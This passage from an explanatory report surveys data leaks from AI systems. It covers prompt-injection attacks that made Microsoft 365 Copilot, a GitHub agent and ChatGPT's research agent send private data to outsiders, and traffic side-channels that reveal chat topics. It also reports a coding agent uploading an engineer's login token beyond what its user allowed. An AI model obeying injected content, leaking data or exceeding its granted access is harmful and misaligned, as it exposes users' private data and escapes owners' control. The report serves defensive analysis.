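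None of the three checked whether the outgoing address contained private data. Each looked for one sign of an attack, which the researchers found a way to avoid. Reddy and Gujral recommend improving the filters and keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's input. They write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. These options limit what the assistant reads, so it misses some relevant information.

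Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system, but the theft was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

Researchers have kept finding similar flaws in Copilot:

- In June 2026, Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, apparently describing the same flaw, wrote that it exposed emails and authentication codes.
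- In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the security company Varonis had bypassed Copilot's safeguards with a chain of flaws called CoSnitch. Microsoft patched it.
- On 3 December, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more flaws, together called ReLeak, that needed only an unread email and an ordinary request to Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed to hold. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and Cato knew of no attacks on customers.

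Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato's researchers, whose team had earlier exposed a similar flaw, concluded that "too little progress has been made".

Excessive access was a clearer cause of a leak on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes the flaw, which Noma Security disclosed in July. An agent that handled public requests could also read all of an organisation's private code, so an outsider could use a public request to make it disclose that code despite GitHub's safeguards. If the agent had been able to read only public code, the same request could not have exposed any private code.

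These are demonstrations with single assistants or agents, and none shows a failure of a filter between cooperating agents. Anthropic's internal log records a real incident, but it also involved a single agent. A coding agent, acting on its own initiative, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. No attacker was involved, and the agent had misjudged what its user would allow.

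### Topics revealed by packet sizes and timing

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without reading any of its words. Many AI services send a reply over the internet a few tokens at a time, so that the user can start reading immediately. Encryption hides the text but not its length, because

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of these pieces reveal what a user asked about. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions of the question held back from training.

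The paper scores the classifiers on how well they found the target conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its detailed results show 17 above 97% and only 13 at 98% or more. The lowest score was 71.2%.

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic.

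This projection is fragile. For four of those models, the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering fell from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tried to catch half of all money-laundering conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce exactly that drop. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) also cautions that the projections depend on limited test data.

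Providers can disguise the traffic in several ways. Adding random text of varying length lowered the score for GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5% to 92.9%. For the same model on OpenAI's service, sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

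OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft added protections against the attack between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice. Some other providers declined to act or didn't respond. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

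Speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead, can also leak information in a similar way. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an eavesdropper could use the traffic to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When the model's output varied little, this worked between 77.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 2% by chance.

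A redaction program or judge can approve every word of a message without changing its traffic pattern. The clinic could reduce the leak by turning off streaming between its agents, since nobody needs to read their messages as they arrive. Each message's total length and response time could still reveal information, so a fixed-length slot number sent at a fixed time would be safer than a free-text summary.

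### Leaks that nobody reports

Security researchers tend to discover leaks by causing them, and they know which data should not come out. An organisation that is not running a test may have nothing to alert it to a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which ChatGPT's research agent sent private data from a user's Gmail account to an outsider. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and employer might have no record of the transfer.

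A filter's own log also omits any leak the filter didn't recognise. Pattern-based redaction missed most of the leaks in El Yagoubi and colleagues' test, so a log of its detections would have missed them too. AWS recommends logging every detection and investigating sudden increases, which could still expose an attack in progress.

A short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the clinic has a 2% chance of noticing any given leak, it has a 36% chance of noticing none of 50 leaks. Reports of "no known exploitation" have the same limitation, especially when an attack leaves few traces. Published flaws also come disproportionately from widely used products that researchers can test, so they are a poor guide to a clinic's private team of agents.

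To estimate how much its filter misses, the clinic would have to send known secrets through its own system and count how many get out, much as Anthropic did with its synthetic attempts.
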